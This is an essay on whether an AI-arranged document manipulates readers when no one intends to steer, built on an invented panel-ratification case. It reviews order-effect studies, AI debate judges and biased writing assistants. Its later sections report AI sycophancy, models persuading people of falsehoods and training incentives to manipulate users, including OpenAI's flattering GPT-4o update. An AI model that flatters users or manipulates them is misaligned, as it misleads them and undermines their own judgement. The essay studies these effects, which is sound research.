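# Legitimate influence and manipulation when no one intends to steer

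## The question and an example

People change one another's minds in many ways, such as by giving reasons, making threats or offering well-timed compliments. Philosophers who study influence ask which of these ways are legitimate. They mostly reserve the word *manipulation* for influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that most people regard as wrongful. In their usual examples, a manipulator, such as a salesman or a jealous friend, wants the other person to believe or do a particular thing.

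Influence can occur without anyone intending to steer. Anyone who sets out a body of arguments has to select, order and group them, and give some more room than others. These choices make up the *arrangement* of the arguments, as distinct from their content. Arrangement can move readers towards a conclusion even when every statement is true, and psychologists have measured such effects. When an AI system arranges the arguments, it may be that nobody chose which conclusion the arrangement favours. If a reader then comes to agree with that conclusion, it is unclear whether the system has manipulated her, whether her agreement is her own, and who is responsible for the influence.

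### The panel case

The following example and its figures are invented. A group of developers has an AI system draft a principle that public bodies should count the welfare of people living a century from now equally with that of people alive today. The developers then ask a panel of 100 people to read a document that sets out the arguments on both sides, and to accept or reject the principle. Every statement in the document is true, and every panel member reads the same arguments. If the document puts the supporting arguments first (layout A), 60 of the 100 would accept the principle, compared with 45 if it puts the objections first (layout B).

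The developers use layout A because test readers rated it clearer. Nobody involved wanted the principle to pass or fail.

The gap of 15 percentage points is the *arrangement sensitivity* of the case, meaning the difference in the share of people who endorse a proposal under two arrangements of the same arguments. If ratification takes a simple majority, the outcome depends on the layout. At least 15 members would say yes under A and no under B, and as many as 55 could if 40 others moved in the opposite direction. If we assume for simplicity that nobody moves the other way, 45 members would endorse the principle under either layout, 40 would reject it under either, and the remaining 15 would vote differently depending on the layout. Nobody, including those 15, can tell who they are, because each member sees one layout and votes once.

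Nothing in the case justifies treating layout B as the fair one and 45 as the true level of support. B is an arrangement too, and perhaps B is the one that pushes fifteen people towards a no.

What the developers knew about the gap may matter a good deal, so the case comes in three versions. In the *unchecked* version, they never looked for a bias, and it did not occur to them that the order might affect the vote. In the *known* version, they compared the layouts, found the 15-point gap, and kept A anyway because it was clearer. In the *missed* version, they tested carefully for such a gap, but the test failed to show it. This can happen even to competent people, since a trial with 200 readers for each layout, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would fail to detect a true difference of 60 against 45 per cent about one time in seven.

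The panel members have the same experience in all three versions, reading the same pages and casting the same votes. So anyone who thinks the developers manipulated the panel in the known version but not in the missed one has to find the difference in the developers. A theory based only on the members' reasoning, or only on the outcome, implies the same verdict for all three versions.

### Ratifying values that an AI system proposes

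The case matters because some proposals for aligning advanced AI (making its behaviour consistent with human intentions, preferences or values) have the system work out candidate values and ask people to approve them. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes an early, related idea. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines it as having the system do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. Yudkowsky considered adding a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome in advance and answer only yes or no. He worried that even a good future would horrify a judge from the present, much as America in 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800.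 The panel case raises a different worry. No judge can take in a whole future, so something has to choose what she sees and in what order, and her yes or no doesn't reveal that choice.

Less ambitious procedures already exist. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked possible responses to prompts on which reasonable users might differ. A reasoning model then looked for places where their rankings differed from those implied by the company's written rules for its models, and it proposed rule changes to narrow the difference. Researchers drafted other proposals, and an internal review decided what to adopt. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so the process had no ratification step. The company also conceded that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy, since people find such parts harder to interpret.

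The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, does go back to its participants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Members of a group first write down their opinions on a question. One language model then drafts candidate group statements, for example 32, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winner, which its members can criticise and send back for revision. When the developers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, they found that this simulated election contributed most to the high levels of endorsement. The system therefore selects a text because people are likely to endorse it, whereas the developers in the panel case selected for clarity and got the extra endorsements without seeking them.

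Language models might also take part earlier, while people are still working out what they think. *Justice After Identity* (2026) proposes using them for reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit each other. A model could compare principles, point out inconsistent judgements and produce counterexamples, though it would have to show a person one of those counterexamples first.

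### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

*Influence* here means any change that one party or system causes in what another person believes, wants, values or does. *Rational persuasion* influences a person by giving her reasons she can assess. *Coercion* changes her options, typically through a threat that leaves her no reasonable alternative. *Manipulation*, according to the philosopher Joseph Raz, leaves her options unchanged but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

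That is more a description than a definition, and philosophers dispute the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, starts with Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya by argument. He might now exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, or focus her attention on what she fears most about her own plan. People usually call all of these manipulation. But dressing well for an interview also influences the interviewer without giving her much of a reason, and few would call that manipulation. Rival accounts distinguish the two by the influencer's state of mind, the influenced person's reasoning, or the effects.

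Layout A is awkward to place. Everything the panel members read is a reason they can assess, which sounds like rational persuasion. Yet the position of an argument on the page is no reason to accept the principle, and position is what moves the fifteen. The tilt is an instance of *structural bias*: a systematic tilt of an arrangement towards one conclusion, although every statement in it is true. (How to say which of two layouts has the tilt is a further problem.)

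Philosophers have discussed a similar question in the debate about nudges, the deliberate use of subtle influences to improve people's choices. Nutrition labels contain only information, but the selection of that information may lead shoppers to weigh health above taste. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. Some defenders of nudges argue that a physician who gives both figures must put one first, so choosing the order deliberately cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of Jones, who cannot avoid bumping into people in a crowded subway car but still does wrong if he uses the crowding to knock a rival for a job out of the door.

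The answer works against people who exploit an unavoidable influence, but not against the passengers who bump into others by accident. The developers in the unchecked version are more like those passengers. In the known version, they are like a passenger who notices that his rucksack keeps pushing people towards the door and leaves it on because it is comfortable.

The same entry discusses an algorithm that tries variations of a platform's interface and keeps those that increase a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. Someone chose the target, but no one may have chosen or foreseen the methods the algorithm settles on. The panel case has no target of that kind, so it is a harder test for the view that influence can be manipulative without intent.

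The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. It describes rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. It calls the distinction contentious in practice and reports that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The panel case partly fits both descriptions. The arguments are honest, but the fifteen do not know what tipped them, and nobody was pursuing a goal about the vote. The report also allows that AI-generated content may have unintended manipulative effects, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes a goal. Its examples include products that developers optimised for user engagement, which is still a goal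 of some sort.

### What a yes is worth

An *endorsement* is a person's considered acceptance of a value, principle or proposal. It can lack autonomy or authenticity, which are different failures. *Autonomy* means governing oneself by forming judgements and choices through one's own capacities and standards. An endorsement has *authenticity* when it is the person's own. Someone may reason carefully, by her own standards, from a prejudice she absorbed as a child, and later doubt that the conclusion was ever really hers. Someone else who blurts out a lifelong conviction under pressure is expressing a view of his own, though he is hardly in command of himself at the time.

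Time might help separate good endorsements from bad ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) formalizes this idea as reflective endorsement, the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when she judges it by the preferences she ends up with. The measure is J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T), where τ is the course of events, θ_T is her preferences at the time T of evaluation, and D_refl is her support on reflection. If a panel member regretted her vote the next morning, the measure would show it. But if a layout altered the standards she later judges by, the measure would miss this, because the layout may have shaped θ_T itself. One of the fifteen might go on endorsing the principle for years, and might have gone on rejecting it with equal conviction had she read layout B.

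### Four questions to keep apart

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of manipulation should answer two questions. The *identification question* is which influences are manipulative. The *evaluation question* is whether manipulation is always wrong and, when it is wrong, what makes it wrong.

An answer to either question limits the possible answers to the other. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, then only rational persuasion is ever legitimate, which few people would accept. The panel case raises a similar problem. If layout A is manipulative merely because its order moved some readers, then a great many honest documents are manipulative, and manipulation in that sense can hardly be a serious wrong. A narrower definition keeps the wrong serious, but it may leave the fifteen with no complaint of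 manipulation.

The main explanations of why manipulation is wrong are that it harms the person, damages her autonomy, or treats her as a thing to operate instead of someone to reason with. The philosopher Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is never wrong in itself and that the wrong always lies in infringing some other right. The fifteen may not have suffered any harm, since the principle may be a good one. Nobody treated them as things to operate, since nobody was trying to steer them. If they have a complaint of the traditional kind, it probably concerns their autonomy.

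A separate question is whether the 60 votes give the principle the authority that ratification should confer. Medical ethicists often treat freedom from manipulation as one of several conditions of informed consent. If a patient agrees to an operation after reading a leaflet from which the printer dropped a line, no one has manipulated her, but her consent is still in doubt. Critics raise a related objection to consensus statements drafted by AI. More than 56 per cent of participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements, but *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds a recurring objection in the critical literature that endorsement is not enough, and that people must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents their contributions. The panel members could hardly contest the layout when they did not know there was another.

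Responsibility does not follow automatically from manipulation either. Young children can behave manipulatively before they deserve much blame. Developers can also be at fault for carelessness without having manipulated anyone, and that charge is strongest in the known version. The missed version is uncomfortable because the 60 votes may be worth less than they appear even though everybody took reasonable care. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a wrong or harm seems to call for blame but nobody meets the conditions for it.

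## How the arrangement of true arguments changes judgement

The 15-point gap in the panel case is invented, but experimenters have found gaps as large among real people, including people who study the questions for a living. Other features of a document besides order can also have this effect.

### What a layout can change

Layouts A and B differ in the order of their arguments. An *order effect* is a difference in judgement caused by the order in which people see the same material. Putting a case first does not always help it, because readers may give more weight either to early arguments, which shape how they interpret later ones, or to late arguments, which they remember best when they answer.

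Even when a document includes every true argument, as both layouts do in the panel case, its author still chooses the examples, and there are usually several fair ones. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave 497 philosophers and 921 other academics a questionnaire about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. Some participants read that a bystander stops it by pushing a man into its path, others that the bystander pulls a lever that drops him there through a trapdoor. Later they all answered an abstract question about whether it is worse to kill one person as a means of saving several others than as a side effect of saving them. Both stories use the man's death as the means, yet 60 per cent of the non-philosophers who had read about the push said it was worse, compared with 50 per cent of those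 who had read about the trapdoor. The philosophers' answers differed in the same direction, 63 per cent to 57, but that difference could be chance. A document about the panel's principle could fairly illustrate it with nuclear waste that leaks in a hundred years or with a tax on poor people today that benefits richer descendants, and the two examples would probably win different numbers of votes.

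*Framing* is the choice of wording or reference point for a fact. In the same questionnaire, some participants read about a disease that threatens to kill 800 people. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain. Programme B is a gamble that has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under A. The results combine answers to this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, using only the scenario each person saw first. Among philosophers, 79 per cent preferred the gamble when they read about deaths and 32 per cent when they read about lives saved. Among non-philosophers, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent.

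Mandel has argued that the two wordings may differ in content, because readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than if exactly 200 were saved. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that experts presumably know to read the numbers as exact, so the effect should have been smaller among experts, and it was not.

The space and emphasis given to an argument influence readers partly through memory and partly as a signal of its importance. A reader who finds two pages on one argument and two lines on another may infer that the author thinks the first matters more. That inference is often sensible when the author is human, but an AI system may have written two pages only because the text was easy to generate. The reader's inference is then reasonable, but the difference in length is not evidence of importance.

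Grouping changes how many considerations there seem to be. Three objections about cost can look like one under a single heading and like three under separate headings. In a related effect, which psychologists call mental accounting, people weigh the same loss differently depending on how they categorize it. For example, someone who has lost a theatre ticket is often less willing to buy another than someone who has lost its price in cash. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested a moral version of this on philosophers and laypeople and found only a weak effect, which was significant in each group on a lenient test but not on a strict one.

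The reader may also stop early. Suppose a document lists six supporting arguments and then six objections, and she stops after eight items. She has seen six arguments for and two against, as if the document had omitted four of the objections. An alternating list would have given her four of each. The panel members read to the end, but their attention may fade before then. In the boxcar questionnaire, participants without special instructions spent a median of 49 seconds on the first scenario and 34 on the second, though they must have been faster partly because the two texts were similar.

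### The trolley experiments

The best-known evidence that order affects moral judgement, even among experts, comes from *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), which compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with people outside academia. Participants rated hypothetical actions on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The scenarios came in pairs, and the researchers varied which came first.

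One pair came from the trolley problem. In *Switch*, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In *Push*, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person into the boxcar's path. Most people accept the first action and reject the second. Another pair concerned moral luck, for example a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl. The last pair concerned acts and omissions, for example snatching a life vest from a drowning person compared with failing to offer him one.

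Order mattered in each group. People who saw Push first tended to condemn both actions, while people who saw Switch first tended to approve of Switch but not Push. Among philosophers, 54 per cent rated the two actions the same when Switch came first, and 73 per cent did when Push came first. The corresponding figures were 55 and 71 per cent for other academics and 53 and 68 per cent for non-academics, so philosophers showed no sign of being less affected by order than the other groups.

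At the end, the researchers asked about the *doctrine of double effect*, the general principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect of bringing it about. This is the standard, though disputed, explanation of why flipping the switch might be permissible when pushing the man is not. In Switch the five would survive even if the side-track were empty, whereas in Push they survive only because the man's body stops the boxcar.

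Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, against 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. The order of the moral luck pair could add to the effect. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to judge the two cases differently, 70 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 per cent when both came in the order that encourages equal ratings. Among those with a doctorate and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. All the philosophers had read every scenario before answering, and most presumably already knew the doctrine.

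Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine did not follow the order in this way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them saw no connection between the abstract question and the stories they had read much earlier. The 2015 paper mentions a tendency in the opposite direction among non-philosophers in both studies but does not explain it. Results for other principles were also mixed. The order of the cases affected philosophers' endorsement of a principle about moral luck, but not their endorsement of one about acts and omissions. Among non-philosophers, it affected endorsement of the principle about acts and omissions, but not the one about moral luck. Order therefore affects verdicts about cases much more reliably than it affects endorsement of principles.

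### Path dependence

*Path dependence* means that a final judgement depends on the route to it, because earlier judgements shape later ones. Order can also affect an answer without path dependence. For example, a reader who forgets the first half of a document may answer differently if the order were different, even if they made no judgements along the way.

The trolley results do look like path dependence, and a toy model reproduces them. Suppose a participant is inclined to call Push wrong, with strength 3, and to call Switch acceptable, with strength 1. She also dislikes treating similar cases differently, with strength 2. If she sees Push first, she calls it wrong. When she then sees Switch, her wish for consistency outweighs her mild approval, 2 to 1, so she calls Switch wrong too. If she sees Switch first, she accepts it. When she then sees Push, her aversion outweighs her wish for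 consistency, 3 to 2, so she calls Push wrong and judges the two cases differently. Her feelings and the rule she uses to weigh them are the same in both orders, but she reaches opposite views about Switch.

If she began with Switch, she has reached different verdicts on the two cases by the time someone asks her about double effect. She needs a reason for the difference, and the doctrine supplies one. If she began with Push, she has no difference to explain, and accepting the doctrine would put pressure on a view she has just formed. Either way, her early verdict has become a premise in her judgement of the doctrine. This fits Schwitzgebel's preferred explanation, that in cases like these philosophers use their skill more to find principles that justify verdicts they have already reached than to apply principles consistently.

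In a comment on Schwitzgebel's account, Jeremy Pierce objected that some philosophers think ethical principles should be drawn from judgements about cases. Reflective equilibrium also allows a person to revise a principle to fit a judgement about a case. Schwitzgebel replied that such reasoning can reach the truth and even defend it soundly. But if a philosopher's principles vary with something she would not herself accept as relevant, she can hardly have been relying on them all along. Whether or not she has reasoned badly, having to start somewhere and caring about consistency are enough to make her conclusions path-dependent.

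The cases that philosophers first considered together may have shaped the views of the whole field. Mike Otsuka suggested in 2008 that philosophers accept diverting the trolley in variants where the side track loops back towards the five partly because they first met those variants alongside a case like Switch. If they had first met them alongside a case like Push, they might have reached the opposite view, and later work would have built on it. In a preliminary look at published papers, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the positions they end up taking. This is weak evidence against Otsuka's suggestion, because authors usually choose the order after making up their minds.

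A panel member who reads several pages of supporting arguments may well form a verdict before she reaches the objections, even though nobody has asked her for one yet. She then reads the objections with a view to defend. Under layout B, where the objections come first, she would read the supporting arguments that way instead. If this is what happens to the fifteen, they may still read all of the material carefully and be able to give reasons for their vote that refer only to its content.

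### Expertise, reflection and replication

The 2015 study tested whether the effects would shrink if people knew the subject or took more time. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited from departments they had not contacted before and told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides, other versions of the scenario and other ways to describe it. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar scenario.

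The order effect on verdicts appeared again. On average, participants rated Switch at 3.2 when it came first and at 4.2 when it came second. A rating of 4 means neither good nor bad, so the order moved the average across the neutral point. Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24 per cent of the time if Switch came first and 45 per cent of the time if Push did. The instruction to reflect made equal ratings less common overall, but it did not detectably reduce the difference between the two orders. The difference was also not detectably smaller among participants who were familiar with the trolley problem, had expertise on it, or had a stable opinion about it before the experiment. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects were no less susceptible to them.

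The order of the cases did not have the same effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect in 2015. That year, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing Push or the trapdoor first, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original one. Unlike the first questionnaire, the second had no moral luck cases, put the disease and nuclear scenarios between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, and asked half of the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who had not heard of such research before answered under conditions close to the original ones, which is too few to settle whether the original difference of 16 points was real.

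This failure matters here because the panel votes on a principle, not a case. The 70 to 28 split is the most striking number in this literature, but it would be unwise to treat it as typical. Two findings have held up. Order changes judgements about particular cases, and expertise offers little protection against this. If a document argues for a principle largely through cases, their order would still affect how the panel judges them, though it is uncertain how much this would change the final vote.

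Horvath and Wiegmann report that later work has confirmed the earlier findings on order. Their own preregistered experiment tested framing and related effects in five moral scenarios. Overall, the wording affected the judgements of both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, and the question mentioned either the five he would save or the one he would kill. This difference in wording had a significant effect only on laypeople, although Wiegmann conceded that the result would not remain significant after correcting for testing several scenarios. Philosophers may therefore have an advantage with some framings, but Horvath and Wiegmann think nobody can tell which ones by reflection alone.

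Trolley cases are also artificial, and a reader may be easier to sway on a contrived puzzle than on a question she has faced in her own life. Schwitzgebel partly agrees with this criticism. The panel's principle is less contrived because it concerns real policy, but most people have probably never had to compare the welfare of someone alive today with that of someone born in a hundred years, and they may have no settled view for the layout to change.

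### When an AI system supplies the arguments

Some recent experiments on argument order have used AI models as judges. They come from research on *debate*, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates on 145 moral and other subjective questions between pairs of language models, drawn from a set of four. The judge was always another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. But the second speaker could read the first one's argument before replying and had the last word, so the two positions differed in content as well as in order.

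Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed that advantage by having the debaters write each round simultaneously. The researchers then showed every debate to the AI judges in both orders. The questions were factual this time, about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Three small open models favoured whichever argument came first. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the correct answer 83 per cent of the time when the correct side came first and 42 per cent when it came second, so across both orders it sided with the first argument about 70 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable model, showed no significant order effect.

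The favoured position differed between the two studies, and in the second, one of the judges showed no effect. Developers therefore cannot correct a layout by assuming that first place always helps. Testing their document on AI readers instead of people would also be risky, because a layout that does not affect a model's judgement may still affect the panel's.

Other parts of the 2026 study did use human participants. In one condition, 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to persuade them of one of two statements. That statement was true for some participants and false for others. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 51 to 49 per cent, because 22.5 per cent of them gave up a right answer and 20 per cent gave up a wrong one. Their average confidence, however, rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. Another 92 people read a debate between two AI systems.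 Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent, and their confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. The adviser could argue for falsehoods, so this is a poor model of the panel's document, but the results do suggest that people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have heard both sides.

AI writing assistants influence people less visibly, because the person writes the text herself and the system only suggests how to continue it. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and others used an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer. The assistant's bias affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, and most of them did not notice the bias.

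Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, with two preregistered experiments and 2,582 participants. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people were again unaware of the bias and its influence on them. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others afterwards. The information in the suggestions did not fully account for the shift, so writing with the assistant seems to have contributed to it as well. One possible explanation is path dependence, because a person who has built a paragraph on a suggested sentence has taken a position that her later answers have to fit.

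The failure of the warnings is less surprising given that the philosophers who knew about framing effects still showed them. A person may believe that arrangement influences readers and still be unable to tell how much it has influenced her. When a commenter asked Schwitzgebel what would happen if participants learned about order effects and could then reconsider, he said he did not know. He thought the knowledge might well weaken the effect, but it might also amplify it by strengthening people's wish to be consistent.

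The assistants differ from layout A because the researchers gave them a side to favour and because their suggestions added one-sided content, while layout A only reorders what everyone reads. The results with the assistants are evidence that people can fail to notice bias, but weaker evidence of how much order alone would change a vote.

Few studies have tested whether such a change lasts. The trolley questionnaires and the AI debates measured judgements within a single session, and an answer on a rating scale differs from a value that a person lives by. For a ratification procedure, though, a temporary shift may be enough, because the principle would already have passed even if the fifteen changed their minds the next morning.

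## How an AI system comes to favour a conclusion that nobody chose

An AI system wrote both layouts for the panel. Its writing habits come from several stages of training and testing, each with its own measure of success. None of these measures refers to the welfare of people living a century from now, but any stage can still tilt the system towards the principle if documents that favour it happen to score better on that stage's measure.

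Much of the evidence concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy differs from structural bias in that a sycophantic answer may be false and its direction depends on the user. But researchers have looked for sycophancy at almost every stage, so their work is a useful guide to how a model acquires an unwanted bias.

### The texts a model learns from

A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. To predict well, it learns the regularities in that text, including the order in which people usually argue. Suppose most essays about future generations make the case for them first and leave the objections until near the end. A model trained on those essays will tend to use the same order simply because it is common. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out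 that models can learn manipulative habits in this way too. Novels contain plenty of examples of manipulation, and developers can't easily filter them out because manipulation is often subtle.

Developers next train the model on selected requests paired with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by imitation, so if the selected answers favour a conclusion, the model comes to favour it too. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. In one of their tests, a user describes her background and beliefs and then asks which of two positions the model supports. The models sided with the user about 72 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 80 to 92 per cent of the time after it. But another kind of sycophancy decreased, as all three models became less likely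 to abandon a correct answer when the user disputed it.

Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and checked which training data activated it most. For each model, the top four datasets all came from fine-tuning. They tended to involve named characters and words such as "pleased" and "glad". This doesn't establish a cause, but it suggests that developers who add friendly conversations to make a model pleasant may also make it somewhat more likely to agree with users, without intending to.

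### The people who rate its answers

Developers also show raters two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. This introduces a tilt if raters prefer answers for reasons other than the qualities the developers care about.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for a preference for agreeable answers in three collections of ratings. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. In HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries.

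Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right, and agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. On contested moral and interpersonal claims, the closest to the panel's principle, the gap was 14.7 points in HH-RLHF, 19.6 in Chatbot Arena and 3.3 in Community Alignment. When a user's moral claim was plainly wrong, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether human raters reward flattery therefore seems to depend a good deal on who they are and what they are instructed to do.

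Raters' own opinions can also affect which conclusion a system favours. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants each gave their positions on four political issues and rated one AI answer per issue. Each of the 20 issues had an answer with an approval score above 0.60 from both sides, but participants preferred one-sided answers that matched their own views to balanced ones. If most of the people who rated drafts of the panel's document already favoured the principle, their ratings could reward a draft that leans towards it, even if each of them was only trying to judge which draft was better.

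### Training that rewards approval

With enough comparisons, developers can train a second model to predict which answers raters will like, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This training maximises approval, so any feature that raises approval becomes more common, whether or not it improves the answer. Carroll and colleagues mention an authoritative tone, which may lead raters to approve of wrong answers.

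Cases where an AI system favours a conclusion that nobody chose can be analysed in terms of *incentives*. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. This can be true even if no designer wanted the behaviour, and whether or not the system itself has intentions. Incentives can be defined more precisely using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system has an incentive to control a variable X if a path runs from its action through X to its reward.

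One example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and receives a reward after each choice. The posts it shows today can affect the user's later state of mind, which in turn affects later rewards. If training maximises the sum of these rewards, the system can get more reward by changing the user in ways that make later rewards easier to get, though its designers may only have wanted to show her posts she likes.

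A change in a person can also be a mere side effect, meaning that the system causes it but the reward does not depend on it. Suppose the developers had rewarded short sentences, and short sentences happened to make the supporting arguments more convincing. Some readers would change their minds, but the reward would be the same if they hadn't. Further training would have no reason to strengthen the effect, and removing it would cost no reward. When there is an incentive, by contrast, further training can strengthen the effect, and removing it means giving up some of what the training maximises. (Carroll and colleagues themselves use "side effect" more broadly, for unwanted changes of either kind.)

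An incentive to manipulate people does not guarantee that a system will learn to do so, because training may be too short or the data too limited for it to find that behaviour. A system with random settings could also manipulate people by chance, without any incentive, though this is very unlikely. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect incentives to explain a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice.

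Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a small effect of this sort in an experiment that used an AI judge instead of human raters. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, some to satisfy these instructions and others to satisfy instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. The first group agreed with users inappropriately more often than the second, and the difference grew with training, as one would expect from an incentive. It was 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps and 2.95 points (39.88 against 36.93 per cent) after 1,000. But the researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy,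 and 20 values picked at random produced differences in both directions.

Yang and colleagues doubt that approval training is the main source of sycophancy. They applied three tests to each of three models, and preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92 per cent of what they scored after it. However, more advanced models that had themselves been through approval training wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples. The small models may therefore have imitated a habit that approval training created in the more advanced ones.

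Training a model on users' approval can also do damage after its release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, none of which the company had intended. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

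### A clarity test that rewards agreement

The GPT-4o update had passed its product tests. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users, seemed to show that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake was to trust the test results over the testers' judgement.

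The developers in the panel case ran a test of this kind when they asked readers to rate the two layouts for clarity. Suppose that readers who end up agreeing with the principle rate the document 8 out of 10, whichever layout they see, and that the others rate it 6. The average ratings are then:

Layout A: 0.60 × 8 + 0.40 × 6 = 7.2

Layout B: 0.45 × 8 + 0.55 × 6 = 6.9

The test selects A, although nobody measured agreement. If p is the share of readers who agree, the average rating is 6 + 2p, so the test ranks layouts by how many people they persuade. If no reader accepts the principle only under B, the 45 who accept it under either layout give both an 8, and the 40 who reject it under either give both a 6. The other fifteen accept it only under A and rate A two points higher than B, which raises A's average over 100 readers by 0.3, the whole difference between the layouts.

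Layout B could lose even if it were the clearer document. If its clearer writing raised every reader's rating by 0.2, it would average 7.1, still below 7.2. If the developers tried 20 equally clear layouts, the most persuasive one would win in a large enough test.

A test like this can also lead developers to choose a layout because of a difference that a check for bias would miss. As in the missed version, a trial with 200 readers for each layout can fail to detect the gap in votes. But if all readers give ratings of exactly 8 or 6, the same trial gives A the higher average more than 99 times in 100, and the developers choose the layout with the higher average. If the ratings varied more, A would win less often but would still be the more likely winner.

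All this assumes that readers find a document clearer when they agree with the principle. Perhaps convinced readers feel that they have understood, and unconvinced readers blame the explanation. But if people give high ratings whenever they reach a firm view, for or against, the two groups' ratings would be closer and the tilt would shrink. It would vanish if their ratings were the same.

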